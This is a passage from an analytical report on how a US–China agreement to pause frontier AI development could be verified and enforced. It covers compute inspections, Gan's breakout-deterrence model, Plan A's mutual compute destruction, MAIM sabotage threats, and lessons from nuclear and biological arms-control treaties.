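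Much of this intrusiveness comes from how low the ceiling is. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ would be looking for groups of about 10,000 chips. Under a limit of 10²⁴, just 100 chips could train a forbidden model in four months, and Scher and colleagues themselves think sites of that size are hard to find. Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their methods might miss smaller projects that turn out to be dangerous.

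The draft requires any project between the two limits to show inspectors its training code and data, and American companies would surely object to showing theirs to Chinese inspectors. The draft gives them some protection by barring inspectors from taking storage devices away. It also limits developers to techniques on an approved list, so their code should contain few methods that the other side does not already know. The data might still be sensitive, and no rule can stop inspectors from remembering what they read.

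Armed forces and intelligence agencies would have similar objections, since many of their computer centres are more powerful than 16 H100s even when they aren't used for AI. The draft would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at these sites. Scher and colleagues admit that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Such treatment would also give any party that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it.

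Gathering chips together creates a related problem. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that other countries could more easily disable a violator's chips. But to a government that fears attack, this is the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman say prevents agreements. The United States would have more to lose because it has far more compute.

Critics could also say that watching computers and researchers so closely would help governments oppress their own people. Scher and colleagues agree this could happen but think the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That answer will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is many decades away, or impossible, would see a large increase in state power for little benefit.

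The paper proposes building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and greater openness. It does not claim that either government would sign today.

### What could make checking impossible

Waiting is also risky. In an August 2026 paper, Barnett considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to.

More efficient training would make training sites harder to find. At the low end of Barnett's range, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years and 40 in five. Inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but probably not one that small. At the high end, where the compute needed falls sixtyfold each year, the model would take fewer than 200 chips after one year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher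 and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

Chips are also spreading to more countries and owners, while companies publish better ways of training models across distant sites. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious flows of data. Barnett would rather prevent the problem by discouraging direct sales to small buyers, who could rent chips in large data centres instead. Honest users would still get most of the benefits, and inspectors would have far fewer buildings to visit.

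The release of a dangerous model would be worse, because governments would have to control everyone able to run it. A model able to do AI research by itself would cause trouble even if its developer kept it private, because rules that track human researchers would no longer be enough. Barnett rates progress in training methods and the development or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, but a government that refuses inspections can still change its mind.

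Barnett acknowledges that neither he nor anyone else can say when any of these changes would go too far, so his warning is hard to test. Delay could also help, since secure chips and discreet monitoring devices are still in development. Coe and Vaynman suspect that an earlier monitoring technology, spy satellites, made arms control more common by reducing the need for inspectors. But even with better monitoring, governments could not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

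As preparation, Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are. Intelligence agencies probably know about the largest ones already, so the exchange would give away few secrets, and each side could easily check whether the other had left one out.

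## Deterring and answering a violation

Discovering a forbidden training run in China would help the United States only if it still had time to respond. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond what an agreement allows, and the response window is the time a state has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Suppose a secret Chinese project would overtake the paused American laboratories in eight months, and the laboratories would need a month to restart. If American inspectors found the project after five months, the United States would have two months to spare. If they found it after nine, the Chinese project would already be ahead, and it would be too late to undo the violation.

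### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a detailed design for a long agreement. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the six authors and that Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario.

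In the plan that the economist Li Gan recounts in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when their systems reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and laboratories train models only at audited sites. Laboratories also publish their training methods, which makes dangerous practices easier to spot. If researchers still cannot make more capable systems safe by 2040, the pause can continue, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

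Plan A allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo says countries returning to the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If extinction was almost certain anyway, a faster race adds little risk, but if the risk was only 10 per cent because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, a failed deal could leave everyone much worse off.

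The plan would deter violations through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If the deal broke down, each side could disable what the other had built since signing, and both would fall back on smaller reserves of compute agreed in advance.

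The team behind Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, one team member cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The writer also sees about a 20 per cent risk that a secret project overtakes the open ones or is on course to do so. These are personal judgements, but they come from people who favour the plan.

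A secret project might use only about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, according to another colleague's estimate for China. Even a slow project might pass the open ones during the pause, because the open ones would stand still for five years. 80,000 Hours reports the authors' view that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, which is plausible while the open projects are advancing.

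### Gan's test of a pause

Gan, who teaches at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals would keep to a pause when either could cheat. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It progresses through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already discovered. At the start, diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

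If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, so it depends increasingly on its own slower research. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up in

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months,

where *G* is the gap, *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is how far the follower's own research takes it each month. For example, let the gap be 30 units, *δ* be 13 per cent and *a* be 1 unit. The follower begins by gaining 4.9 units a month, and at that speed it would need about six months. Because diffusion fades, it actually needs about 12.

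In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months even while both countries pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months by month 24.

Gan then asks whether monitoring that both countries would accept can still deter a breakout. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a mutual race, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 0.6 from staying paused while its rival breaks out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race. If inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country ends its pause and the country that broke out gets only 1, the same as in a mutual race.

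A cheat with a 32 per cent chance of being found in time can therefore expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Let *w* be the response window in months and *m* the rate at which monitoring would uncover a breakout, in findings per month. To give inspectors that 32 per cent chance, monitoring must satisfy

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The two conditions can both hold only if 27 × 0.383 / *w* is at most 1.5, so the response window must be at least 6.89 months. If a country can restart without delay, its window is as long as the rival's catch-up time:

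| Months since the pause began | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden on each country would outweigh the benefits of the pause. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

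A fixed standard for inspectors would fail even sooner. Inspectors who promised to find any breakout within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12, when a secret project could catch up in 8.61 months.

Deterring a breakout also takes much less monitoring than preventing one. At Gan's minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried to break out would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that would tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of a successful breakout would need monitoring that cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times the gain from cooperating. Gan's minimum is therefore enough only if the rival weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes.

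### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

Gan varies his assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
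| Diffusion provides 41 per cent of the follower's progress at first | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but remains six months behind | Never |

In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going almost to the end of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. Spending on cheaper inspection technology before a deal could therefore matter as much as its terms.

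Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. The follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so both countries will pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat.

More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would at least let an agreement with such a follower begin. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a short lead is not decisive. It lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but never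 starts if six months is enough.

China may be closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to his leader. The follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories have about 6 per cent as much compute as the top American ones. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so Chinese research would run at about a quarter of the American speed if both countries' models were equally capable. In the closest case he calculates, the agreement lasts only until month 8. This comparison assumes that both countries devote similar shares of their compute to research, which outsiders cannot easily check.

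Keeping secrets from the follower would lengthen the window. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Plan A's openness would shorten the window. Its co-author estimates that secret projects could use 38 per cent of all AI progress if laboratories published their methods, but only 7 per cent if auditors worked in isolation and revealed almost nothing. The co-author accepts this leakage because open research would let many outsiders check whether development was safe. The plan also aims to get more of its progress from extra chips than from better methods, because guards can keep chips out of a secret project.

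### How far to trust the result

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked everything himself. He takes several important inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the values that the countries in his model place on survival and control. He also assumes the cost of monitoring. The date of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast.

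The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it assumes little more than that compute grows during the pause. A treaty could keep the window from shrinking by stopping both countries from adding chips. The same secret project would then need as long to catch up in month 24 as in month 1. But a freeze on chips would preserve the American advantage in compute and limit many peaceful uses of AI.

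Gan's pause also begins earlier than Plan A's, when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems rather than when it matches top experts. In his model, a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months after such a breakout would still reach expert-level AI first. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead, perhaps by attacking its rival's computers or weapons.

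Gan's model includes the price of inspections but not the secrets they reveal. Coe and Vaynman think that revealing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. If this risk deterred either government as much as a doubling of the price of monitoring, Gan's agreement would never begin. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. However, he considers only a single round of decisions, and governments that expected to renew the agreement many times might have more reason to keep it.

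The chance of catastrophe also depends heavily on what happens after the pause. If the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI, a 24-month pause lowers that chance to 7 per cent, from 80 per cent in a race. If the second country carries on and its AI remains dangerous, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

### What a wronged country could do

A country that discovers a breakout can choose among several responses:

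| Response | Effect on the violator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resume development | It loses the chance of an unopposed lead | The race starts again, with more compute |
| Withdraw benefits | It loses shared models, compute or income | It may value a decisive lead much more |
| Impose sanctions | It loses trade and supplies | It can keep using the chips it already has |
| Sabotage the project | It loses time, equipment or data | It may retaliate, and the evidence may be wrong |

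In Gan's model, a country can respond to a violation only by resuming development. This threat deters a rival only if the wronged country would rather race than stay paused, and fear of AI can make it prefer to stay paused. Under the much higher risks from Gan's simulation, where a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower break out than race too. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the shrinking window ends the agreement at month 10.4. The governments that most want a pause because they fear AI may therefore be the least able to defend it by threatening to race.

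Withdrawing benefits and imposing sanctions can strengthen a weak threat. If a country caught cheating in time also lost benefits worth 0.5 in Gan's example, monitoring would need to catch only 26 per cent of breakouts in time, instead of 32, and the agreement would last until about month 26. Both penalties must begin before the breakout succeeds, since a country with a decisive strategic advantage could probably ignore them. They are better suited to smaller violations. If China left 500 chips off its declaration, Washington could suspend some licences to rent chips abroad until inspectors had counted the missing chips, whereas restarting the race would be far out of proportion.

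Plan A's compute destruction resembles sabotage that both sides have agreed to in advance. The co-author prefers sites close to the rival because their owner, unable to defend them, would destroy them on leaving rather than fight. More distant sites would be more likely to cause a war over who controlled them. But destroying declared data centres would punish the cheat without stopping a secret project that used hidden chips elsewhere, so the reserves would have to be large enough for the other side to catch up.

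The destruction would also be very expensive. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, because AI does most other work. A president would have to consider whether to shut down much of the economy over a suspected violation. The co-author suggests that each country's reserve could include specialised chips that can run only safer models, which would reduce the economic damage. Even so, a rival might doubt that anyone would carry out the destruction.

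### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also threaten sabotage without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate its rivals through AI, they sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Because every state expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid.

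Threatening to damage a rival's project has some advantages over threatening to resume racing. A country that is behind can make the threat even though it would probably lose a race. Carrying it out does not require building a second dangerous system, so even a government terrified of superintelligence can make the threat believably. A state with a harmless project would also have a reason to admit inspectors, since they could show its rivals that there was nothing to attack.

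The first difficulty is knowing when to act. Almost everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has been launched, but a forbidden training run may look like ordinary work. A breakthrough in methods might not show up in satellite pictures or power use. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it has to strike first, based on an estimate of what the other side's AI will soon be able to do. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that critics at the research groups MIRI, RAND and IAPS have raised similar concerns about detection, vague red lines and escalation.

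Preparing an attack could itself cause escalation. To be able to disable a Chinese data centre at short notice, American hackers might have to break into its network months earlier. Chinese engineers who discovered the intrusion could not easily tell whether it was preparation for stopping a breakout or for starting a war. Even a successful attack might gain little time if the laboratory had copied its model elsewhere, and the victim would rebuild with better defences.

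An agreement could reduce these problems by defining in advance what counts as a breakout and giving each side a way to disprove a false accusation. It would not eliminate them, because the most dangerous project would be one that inspectors had not found.

### How likely is preventive war?

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a much weaker position later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five kinds of catastrophe that racing could cause. They think such a war is particularly plausible if a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage cannot convincingly promise not to use that advantage for domination. Even so, they regard carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing.

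Whether an attack would make sense to a government depends on more than its fear of losing. Let *q* be the chance that the suspected breakout is real and would be decisive, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the harm from letting it succeed, and *c* the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, let *L* be 100 and *s* be 50 per cent. If attacking means a war with losses of 20, the government must be more than 40 per cent sure of the breakout before attacking. If it can use a cyberattack with losses of 5, it must be more than 10 per cent sure. Sabotage with smaller losses for the attacker may prevent a full war, but it also makes attacks on flimsy evidence more tempting. If the cyberattack had a 30 per cent chance of leading to the same war, its expected losses would rise to 11 and the threshold to 22 per cent.

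One reason to consider preventive war unlikely is that both countries have nuclear weapons. If that raised the loss from attacking to 80 in the example, even a government certain of the breakout would not be justified in attacking. But a government that expected its own destruction would have little left to lose. Katzke and Futerman cite role-playing games as evidence that a losing country might attack, though the players knew that nobody would die.

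At present the sceptics seem to have the stronger case, since neither government behaves as if it expects the other to gain a decisive advantage within months. That could change quickly if AI began to improve much faster, and officials would then have less time to check an ambiguous discovery before judging it. If they had seven months to respond, they could spend a week calling their counterparts and inspecting the suspected site. If they had only a few days, they might have to choose between attacking on a guess and risking being too late.

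## What nuclear arms control and other precedents show

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode an offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to settle the dispute. Over the next three decades the two governments set up faster communications and agreed to limit their nuclear tests, missiles and missile defences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences help show which policies would fail.

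The main precedents had very different results:

| Agreement | How the parties checked it | What it did not prevent | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | An international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear activities | The Soviet bomb of 1949 | Never adopted |
| Hotline (1963) | Regular test messages | Later crises | Still in use |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Each country's own sensors | Underground tests | Still in force |
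| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | International inspectors | Secret weapons programmes and North Korea's bomb | Still in force |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) | Satellites | More warheads on each missile | Five years and 30 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Inspectors and satellites | A banned Russian missile | 31 years |

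### An offer from the stronger side

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and American officials expected others to build them. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium and every dangerous step in using it. The authority's members would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

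The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its weapons work while America still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first, and neither country would make the first move. Studies in Hatz's review attribute the failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Beijing could raise the same objection to a freeze on AI chips.

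A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch's speech, and Soviet spies had already obtained American designs. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, concludes from this spying that a country leading in AI cannot rely on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety research. He expects that rivals would stay close behind even if security were as tight as the wartime bomb project's.

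### What the Cuban crisis made possible

The US–Soviet hotline agreement of June 1963 was easier to reach than arms limits because it did not restrict either side's weapons. Both governments feared an unintended war, and neither could gain much by cheating. The hotline carried typed messages, which both governments thought were less likely than speech to cause misunderstandings.

During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the area were going to help a damaged American ship. A message through the AI incident channel might likewise give an innocent explanation for something that looks like an attack. But Soviet forces could check Johnson's message by watching where the aircraft went, while Chinese engineers might be unable to tell what an American AI agent was about to do.

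In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had reached milk and children's teeth, so each country's tests were harming its own people as well as foreigners. The three governments had hoped to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three, so the ban did not cover underground tests.

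Each country could use its own sensors to detect the tests banned by the 1963 treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no clear, prominent case of a country breaking a nuclear test ban, though experts still disagree about a suspected explosion in 1979. But the superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, which the treaty allowed. A limit on training in large data centres could similarly push developers towards smaller groups of chips that are harder to find.

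### Reactors in exchange for inspections

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share the benefits of nuclear energy under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but its first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. An agreement to share AI for peaceful uses would need to define "peaceful" more exactly.

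The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) tied benefits to inspections more firmly. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and to accept inspectors in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

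Some countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. Baker reports that this was critical in easing these worries. The nuclear-armed states gave up little, since inspectors did not have to see their weapons. The United States could make a similar gesture by opening some commercial data centres to foreign inspectors before asking for access to Chinese ones.

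IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a country has declared with what they measure on site. They usually visit every one, three or 12 months, depending on how quickly the material could be turned into a bomb. Critics say these intervals are out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster. Inspectors of an AI pause would run into the same problem if they kept to a fixed schedule, as Gan's model showed.

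The original inspections also focused on sites that countries had declared. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones, and part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors investigate many other places. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that appears to have pursued a weapon under this protocol, and inspectors found traces of its undeclared work.

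Even with these powers, the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies and can take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it had still not finished evaluating possible secret activities in 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger agreement. Governments may tolerate such delays if building a bomb takes years, but an AI breakout might take months.

No country is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets members withdraw with only three months' notice. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a country leave legally just when it was ready to race for transformative AI.

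*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a comparable bargain for AI, in which only countries with approved rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. This might work with countries that depend on foreign chips and are far from building frontier models. But China makes some of its own chips and has models only months behind the best, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1968 than to that of a country asking for a reactor. Washington and Beijing could still agree on rules for everyone else, as Washington and Moscow did, but other governments might resent those rules, and they would do little to slow AI development in the United States or China.

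### From satellites to inspectors

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's launchers from space. Both feared that good missile defences would let a rival strike first and then block the weakened retaliation. In May 1972 they signed SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The Soviets refused inspections for fear of spying, so both sides instead promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

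Satellite images showed how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several on a single missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands. An agreement based on counting AI chips would similarly miss improvements in training methods.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989. The treaty survived the dispute, partly because one radar could not suddenly change the balance of power. Governments would have less time to argue about a secret AI project, because it might change that balance suddenly. President George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences, so he gave the required six months' notice and the treaty ended in 2002.

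The INF Treaty went much further than SALT I by abolishing a class of missiles, some of which could reach their targets within minutes. Gorbachev's concessions made it possible. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. Later treaties extended inspections to long-range weapons. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.

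Armed forces wanted an exemption from inspections in a crisis, so START I, signed in 1991, let the United States or the Soviet Union suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. A similar clause in an AI agreement might make inspections more acceptable to generals, but inspectors would have to leave just when each side most wanted to know what the other was doing.

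The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because intelligence agencies detected the missile. But Russia kept the missile despite five years of accusations. China had never joined, and an American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty. The Trump administration cited those missiles as a further reason to leave.

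### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons were of little use to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and did not want poorer countries to develop their own. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for all its members but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

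The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

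Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, the ban may have failed partly because of a trust dilemma. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it had no good way to prove it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years trying to add inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies. AI companies could make both arguments against inspections of their own work.

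Countries sometimes comply with arms control agreements even when nobody is inspecting them. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian warheads, had no verification system of its own. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies could not promise to detect a Russian violation once an older treaty's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply because the weapons were expensive to maintain. Inspections matter more when a country would gain a lot by cheating, as it might with transformative AI.

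### Why China has stayed out of nuclear limits

Chinese leaders have some reason to see arms control as something stronger countries use against them. A declassified telegram from July 1963 shows that Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to ask whether Khrushchev would act to stop China from getting the bomb, or would accept American action. Khrushchev did not take up the idea. Beijing called the test ban a fraud and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, and was one of the five countries that could keep their nuclear weapons under the NPT.

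China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. Trump has wanted a treaty with China and Russia to reduce all three countries' arsenals since his first term, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's estimate of Chinese warheads rose from just over 200 in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, while the United States had about 3,700. Many in Washington think this growth makes a limit more urgent, though Beijing could reply that it still has only about a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

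A freeze on nuclear warheads would keep China behind the United States, an equal limit at the American level would let China build thousands more, and an equal limit at the Chinese level would require deep American cuts. A limit on each country's total AI compute would present the same choices, with an even larger gap between the two countries.

Beijing has also broken off nuclear talks over an unrelated dispute. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not rule out a narrow commitment, since Xi agreed four months later that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI inspections could not work if either government suspended them whenever the two sides quarrelled over Taiwan.

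Hotlines have been unreliable for the same reason. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. The AI incident channel would be more useful if both governments promised to answer it even during a dispute.

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on verification in the 1990s. They studied ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and gave a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The following year, a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. The exchanges then stopped. Much of the work had concerned ordinary security equipment, but few politicians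 wanted to defend it after the accusations of spying. Joint research on AI safety would be similarly vulnerable, especially while American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models.

Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, suggests that complex safety technology is harder to share because experts have to work closely together, which requires trust and may expose secrets. If that also holds for AI, the US and China could probably exchange accident warnings long before they could work together on securing chips.

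China declined to join the US–Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The last treaty setting those limits, New START, expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor, according to *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026). At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but did not say when it would begin. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits, provides for no inspections and does not mention AI. Putin said that it would not force anyone to comply.

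City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called for upholding the NPT, keeping communication channels open and setting up ways to manage crises. China's position on nuclear weapons therefore resembles what it has accepted on AI so far. In both areas, it supports communication and rules against proliferation but has not agreed to limit its own capabilities.

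The three leaders also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on those words in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The leaders of the five NPT nuclear powers used them again in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and no treaty followed. Gorbachev followed the statement with concessions that required sacrifice, but the leaders in Shenzhen have not yet done so.

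### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. Officials would therefore have to restrict a product that companies want to sell to millions of people.

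AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, and they are harder to separate from the dangerous ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, so inspectors can tell the fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment. They have no comparable measurement for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because defenders and attackers can use the same model.

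A country's position changes greatly when it acquires its first nuclear weapon. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI instead grows gradually. Any limit on AI is therefore likely to be more arbitrary than a ban on acquiring the bomb, and each side will want to move it a little. This difference would matter less if AI brought a decisive strategic advantage, but nobody can say in advance which model would do so.

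Software is also much easier to spread than nuclear material, because a thief can copy a stolen model any number of times. Hatz notes that compute researchers have found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model, which could weaken controls on chips.

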